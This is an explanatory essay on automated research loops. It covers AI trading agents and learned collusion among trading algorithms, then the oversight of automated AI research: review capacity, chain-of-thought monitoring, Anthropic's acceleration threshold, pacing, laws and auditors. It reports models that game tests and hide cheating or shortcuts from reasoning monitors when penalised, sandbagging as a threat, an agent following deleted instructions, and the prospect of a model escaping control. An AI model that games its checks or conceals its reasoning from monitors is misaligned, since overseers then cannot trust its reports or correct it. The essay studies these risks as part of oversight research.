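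Acting alike isn't always harmful. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) placed language models in a classic experiment where people trade an asset of known value and often create a bubble. The models' strategies varied less than people's, and the models did not reliably produce large bubbles. But because the asset's value was known, the models had a correct answer to agree on.

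The size of the danger depends on how closely the strategies' returns move together. If $N$ equally large funds each have volatility $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their combined portfolio has volatility

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho}.$$

The NBER digest gives an average correlation of 0.021 between AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 between other funds with the same type of strategy. The combined volatility of 50 funds would be about 20 per cent of a single fund's at a correlation of 0.021, 38 per cent at 0.124 and 71 per cent at 0.5.

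This is good evidence that AI-driven funds were not herding up to 2024. It is weaker evidence about loops that share a few language models, because many of those funds probably built their own models. An average over many years can also hide a few days when everybody sells at once.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied traders that have private information about an asset's value and use reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to earn more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises their finding that the traders earned more than they would have in a competitive market, without any agreement, communication or intent. They did so by reacting too little to what they knew, which made prices less informative and the market less liquid.

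A simple example shows why holding back pays. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $v$ more than its price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by $\lambda$. If they buy $x_1$ and $x_2$ units, the first trader earns

$$x_1\bigl(v - \lambda(x_1 + x_2)\bigr).$$

If the two traders compete, each buys $v/3\lambda$ units and earns $v^2/9\lambda$, and the price moves two thirds of the way to the true value. If both hold back and buy $v/4\lambda$, each earns $v^2/8\lambda$, which is 12.5 per cent more, and the price moves only halfway. But one trader could then earn another 12.5 per cent by buying more while the other still holds back, so both will keep holding back only if something prevents this.

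Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two mechanisms that keep trading algorithms from competing aggressively. One is the threat of punishment. Each algorithm learns that trading more aggressively provokes the others to do the same. This works only when prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large. The other is a shared learning bias, which they call "artificial stupidity" and which persists even in efficient markets. For example, an algorithm that loses money on a few large trades through bad luck may stop making such trades before it learns that they are profitable on average. If every algorithm makes this mistake, they all trade too little and all profit.

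*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a similar result from Cont and Xiong for market makers, which quote prices for both buying and selling. The market-making algorithms settled on a wider gap between the two prices than competition would produce.

These results come from models and don't show that trading firms' algorithms collude now. A loop that only runs backtests can't learn to collude by punishing rivals, because past prices don't react to its trades. The risk is greater if a loop keeps whichever version earns most in live trading, though it would learn slowly because those results are noisy.

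Firms can't easily detect this kind of collusion. RTS 6 requires each firm to monitor its own trading for manipulation, but a colluding algorithm looks cautious when viewed alone. A regulator that can see every firm's orders could look for traders who consistently underreact to information. It would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as a firm wanting to take less risk.

### One change, from proposal to order

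Suppose a European investment firm runs an automated research loop on a momentum strategy, which buys shares that have recently risen. The agent proposes measuring the rise over 10 days instead of 20, which makes the strategy trade about twice as often.

| Step | What happens | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent edits a research copy of the strategy | The person running the loop |
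| Backtest | The evaluator scores the edit, then a holdout checks it | The acceptance rule, or whoever controls the holdout |
| Classification | The firm decides whether the change is material, which it is, because the decision rule is different | Risk or compliance staff, if they know about it |
| Testing | The firm tests the algorithm's behaviour, including in stressed markets | The testers |
| Authorisation | The designated person reviews the change and the firm records it | The designated person |
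| Deployment | The firm sets limits and starts with small positions | Risk staff, by refusing to allocate capital |
| Order | Software checks the price, size and running total | An automatic block, or the broker if the firm trades through one |
| Monitoring | The trader and independent risk staff watch for alerts | Either of them, with the kill function |

Classifying the agent's edits is the weakest step, because an edit that the agent labels a routine recalibration could skip testing and authorisation if nobody checks the label. The agent therefore shouldn't classify its own edits. The kill function is a last resort, since it cancels unexecuted orders but can't reverse completed trades.

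An American hedge fund that is neither a bank nor a broker faces fewer compulsory checks. The American rules described here don't require it to classify, test or authorise the change, though it has duties to its investors under other laws. The first check these rules require is the broker's, after the fund has sent the order but before it reaches the market.

### Approving strategies or limiting them

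The case for having a person approve every strategy is that somebody then has to understand it and answer for it. A person can also notice mistakes that pass every automatic check. In an early version of AQuA, a person found the look-ahead error that the checking agent had approved.

Approval works badly if people stop thinking about what they approve. Thompson reports in Hedgeweek that H2O Asset Management let its AI system suggest trades, then removed the suggestions because portfolio managers were deferring to them too much. A reviewer with 15 machine-written strategies to review in a week would be under even more pressure to defer, and their signature on each one would be weak evidence that they had evaluated it carefully.

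Limits on capital, speed and authority work at the speed of the algorithm, without needing anyone's attention, and contain the damage from a strategy that nobody understands. But a firm needs a limit on its total loss as well as on each strategy. If it runs 200 strategies and each can lose \$100,000, it could lose \$20 million. If each has a 5 per cent chance of reaching its limit, the expected loss from those failures is \$1 million, whether or not the failures are independent. The \$20 million loss is almost impossible if the failures are independent, but much more likely if the strategies all rely on the same signal.

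The limits also have to be in code that the agent can't change. A limit written in a prompt offers little protection. For example, Barton and colleagues' agent kept following instructions after they had been deleted. ESMA's standard for human traders is a good model. Under it, a trader must not be able to override a hard block alone or get around it by splitting a large order into small ones.

Firms would do better to rely on limits for routine changes and save human approval for a few important decisions. People would approve the loop's goal, its evaluator, the kinds of strategy it may deploy and any increase in its capital. They would also review a sample of routine changes. European firms would still need a person to authorise each substantial update, but they could deploy less often to allow enough time for each review. These controls would not prevent crowding or collusion, which only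 somebody with data from many firms can detect.

Increasing a strategy's capital is the hardest of these decisions. A pilot of a few weeks can show that orders go through correctly, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the strategy makes money. Few firms will wait the years it takes to find out, so someone has to decide how much money to risk on weak evidence.

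## Overseeing automated AI research

When a research loop produces a better AI model, that model helps with the next round of research, so an unnoticed flaw can pass into later models and into the AI tools that people use to check them. A trading firm can limit a strategy's losses even if nobody there understands the strategy, but AI companies have no safeguard that simple for these research loops.

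Some flaws in automated research will be accidental, such as a bug in a scoring script, but others could come from a model working against its supervisors. Such a model might engage in sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could, for example on safety research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats "diffuse sandbagging" as a separate threat. Some of the company's defences, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of code changes, can stop an action before it happens. Others involve reviewing records of the models' actions afterwards. Both kinds depend on a person or program that can keep up with the work and understand it.

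### Review capacity

The most detailed evidence on how review changes when AI multiplies the amount of work to be reviewed comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. Ten months later the engineers had roughly met that goal, and about 90 per cent of changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

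The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

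Judging from these shares, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the total grew much larger and a larger share of it went unreviewed.

Quality did not obviously drop. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. Missed defects could matter more in AI research, because a subtle error in a safety test may just produce a reassuring score, without the complaints that would reveal a broken website.

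*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI's work. Among developers the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30 per cent, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Review rates also overstate human oversight, because a person can approve a change without understanding it. Comprehension audits would address this by checking whether people still understand the research that AI does for them.

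*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that handing reviews to AI solves the problem of having too many changes to review. Nearly all the developers it surveyed had some experience of AI review, and 79 per cent used AI to understand changes. Developers seem to turn to AI review because they are already overloaded. AI reviews also create work, since 89 per cent of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid.

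When people can't review every change, they can review a sample. Suppose reviewers look closely at 21 per cent of changes and spot half the faults in what they read. A single bad change then has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If a model makes ten bad changes, and each is caught or missed independently, reviewers will catch at least one about 67 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to detect repeated bad changes, but a poor way to stop a single serious act, which must be blocked in advance.

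Companies also hope to automate safety research so that it keeps pace with other AI research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to reduce the failure. It improved the target benchmarks for all ten without making the models less capable. These improvements are useful if the benchmarks measure the right thing. But because the evaluator is fixed, a better score on a test of deception might mean that the model is more honest or only that it has got better at that test. Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging.

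### Monitoring written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use other models to read it. The reasoning often clarifies actions that are ambiguous on their own, such as whether an agent deleted a failing test because the test seemed wrong or just to get a better score. Hard problems also tend to require written reasoning, because a model can do only limited computation for each word it produces and needs the text to hold its intermediate steps.

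In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested at OpenAI whether a monitor catches more cheating when it can read an agent's reasoning. On coding tasks where the agent had learned to cheat systematically, a monitor that read its reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the agent for reasoning about cheating. With enough training, it continued to cheat but stopped writing about it in its reasoning.

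Google accidentally produced the same effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training rewards both equally. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would therefore have made the model's behaviour seem much more improved than it was.

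Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule is simple enough when people write the training recipe, but harder to enforce when a research loop writes it. The loop could add such a penalty, or shorten the reasoning to save money, and register only a higher score. The evaluator would have to test whether the reasoning is still honest. One way is to plant shortcuts whose use a program can detect, then measure how often the model mentions the ones it takes. If that share falls, the loop should reject the new recipe even if everything else improves.

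### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Company safety policies are supposed to specify in advance when research has become automated enough to need stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

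Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The company was less certain in the version it kept private, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report from a cybersecurity perspective, states that the company's best task-based tests had saturated and no longer helped much.

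On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold at which AI significantly accelerates R&D. Anthropic had not yet judged any current model to have crossed that threshold, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. The next day, Cotra interpreted METR's estimate of a doubled pace as showing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

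Anthropic came to a similar conclusion on 10 November, when it said in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card's is about a single model and the amendment's is about where the company's research is heading.

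Nobody can measure progress precisely enough for a threshold of exactly 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private August report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's later overall estimate, about twice the earlier pace, has a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A policy could act on the top of the range, which would have triggered the threshold earlier but would sometimes trigger it by mistake.

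Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, the company dropped an earlier promise to hold models back until particular safeguards were ready. The policy now relies mainly on published risk reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to the prospectus, the company has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding. According to 杨, Anthropic is considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

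### Pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. Anthropic therefore delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons for the delay, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

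Under the second measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human guidance. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

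The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time these measures gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
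| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's staff and agents can keep looking for better algorithms in the meantime, so the model they start training in January will probably be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. All of these figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain, but the ranking is easy to believe. The six weeks may still have been worthwhile, since better security and alignment are useful even if the dangerous capabilities arrive at nearly the same time.

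A waiting period has a larger effect because it repeats with every new model. In the earlier example from Burtsev's epidemic model, with a six-month cycle, an early gain took at least 11.6 months to double. Adding 14 days to each cycle raises that minimum to 12.5 months, and adding 60 to 90 days raises it to between 15.5 and 17.4 months. The effect of a fixed wait grows as the cycle gets shorter, so with a two-month cycle, 14 days would lengthen the doubling time by 23 per cent instead of 8.

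This arithmetic assumes that every improvement has to wait, but Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. A loop that improved a model or its harness in many small steps might never trigger the rule, just as a series of small recalibrations can change a trading algorithm without anybody testing the result. Comparing each version with the last one that completed a full wait would catch most of these gradual improvements.

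### Laws on internal use

A model can speed up or damage research months before any customer uses the model. Laws that apply only after a company releases a model would not cover this earlier use. California's law does cover it, and other laws differ on whether they do.

| Law | Start | Does it reach models used only inside a company? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days |
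| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Probably, since its final text largely follows California's | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Probably, since it resembles California's | The same kind of framework, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | In stages from 2025 | Unclear | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
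| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Not law | Yes | Accept government evaluators inside the company |

Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of that risk, by default every three months. But the company writes its own framework, and it doesn't need state approval before using a model for research. The more detailed report on each new model is due only when the company makes the model available to others.

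These duties apply to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that used its models only internally and sold nothing would be exempt, even though it would be the clearest case of the problem. New York uses the same threshold, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 may add the most oversight. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework for internal use, which the public can't tell from the framework alone. But a company can change its research agents several times between audits.

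A company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that the company uses internally but never sells. The Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act excludes research and development before that. Its preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence of the preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

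The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would go much further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no existing law in the table allows. Most of these measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed the draft in early December 2026, they would have begun in mid-2028. By then, Anthropic's research would already be close to fully automated, according to Todd's extrapolation.

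### Keeping people in the research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, propose changing the goal of the research instead of adding checks to it. Companies would aim to build AI that is good at doing research with people, rather than AI that does research without them. They would create benchmarks and training data for collaboration at every stage, from choosing a problem to interpreting the results. People who took part in the research would understand it better than people who only approved it at the end.

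Weston and Foerster also think research would go faster with people and AI working together, because they are good at different things. That is plausible now, since people still mostly choose which problems are worth solving, but the advantage may not last. If people keep even a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can never go more than ten times as fast as it did without AI, however good the models become. That limit is a benefit to somebody worried about an intelligence explosion, but a company that accepts it could lose to one that doesn't.

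### A verifiable joint slowdown

This competitive pressure is the main argument for a coordinated slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a mechanism for rival companies and governments to coordinate a slowdown and verify each other's compliance. Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake* reports that Anthropic said it would join if its rivals verifiably did. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60 per cent. A company that accepts this estimate but expects its competitors to carry on without it can gain much more time only through an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the company's first prospectus as ruling out most pacing unless the whole industry takes part.

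Lifland goes further and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international agreements. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country can't provide enough time. If Amodei is right that careful companies can solve the problem much sooner, the lead may be enough.

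Limits on either training runs or AI research would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can look for a large new training run because it needs a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside whether existing chips are serving customers or running experiments. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. This would limit the research loop more directly than a cap on training runs, but inspectors would need to see how each company uses its chips.

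### Auditors with full access

Outside auditors are useful even without an agreement, because honest companies can still miss problems or describe them in the most reassuring way. Anthropic's August report is a good example. The public read that research was not yet twice as fast, while METR could read that the company thought it might be. The report also disclosed that an Anthropic safety classifier for chemical and biological risks had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for eleven months.

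The value of a review depends heavily on the reviewers' access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's review of the section on automated research drew on much more internal data. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, who can check that a company's safety practices work as described. Anthropic has begun to work with some.

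An evaluator who can see everything may still be able to publish very little, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the redacted material, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A less dramatic solution would be a regulator that could read the material in confidence. The regulator could also act on what it read, whereas an evaluator can only report a problem and hope that the company responds. Amodei has proposed giving the government the power to block dangerous models, including ones that a company uses only internally.

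### Building resilience first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put less weight on controlling what happens inside AI companies. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and also want to reform institutions. Resilience means being able to withstand harm from any source, for example by fixing vulnerable software, improving security at hospitals and power companies, and preparing to detect new diseases. These measures would help against a model that a criminal downloads or a foreign company builds, whereas an audit of Anthropic would not. They would still be worth having if the forecasts of self-improvement turned out to be wrong.

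Defenders may run short of time, because many hospitals and water companies take years to replace old software, while a research loop might produce a much more capable model within months. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that slow-moving people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, defenders have time to prepare for dangers that come from people adopting AI. They have much less time to prepare for a single model escaping control inside the company that built it, because that wouldn't depend on anybody else adopting it.
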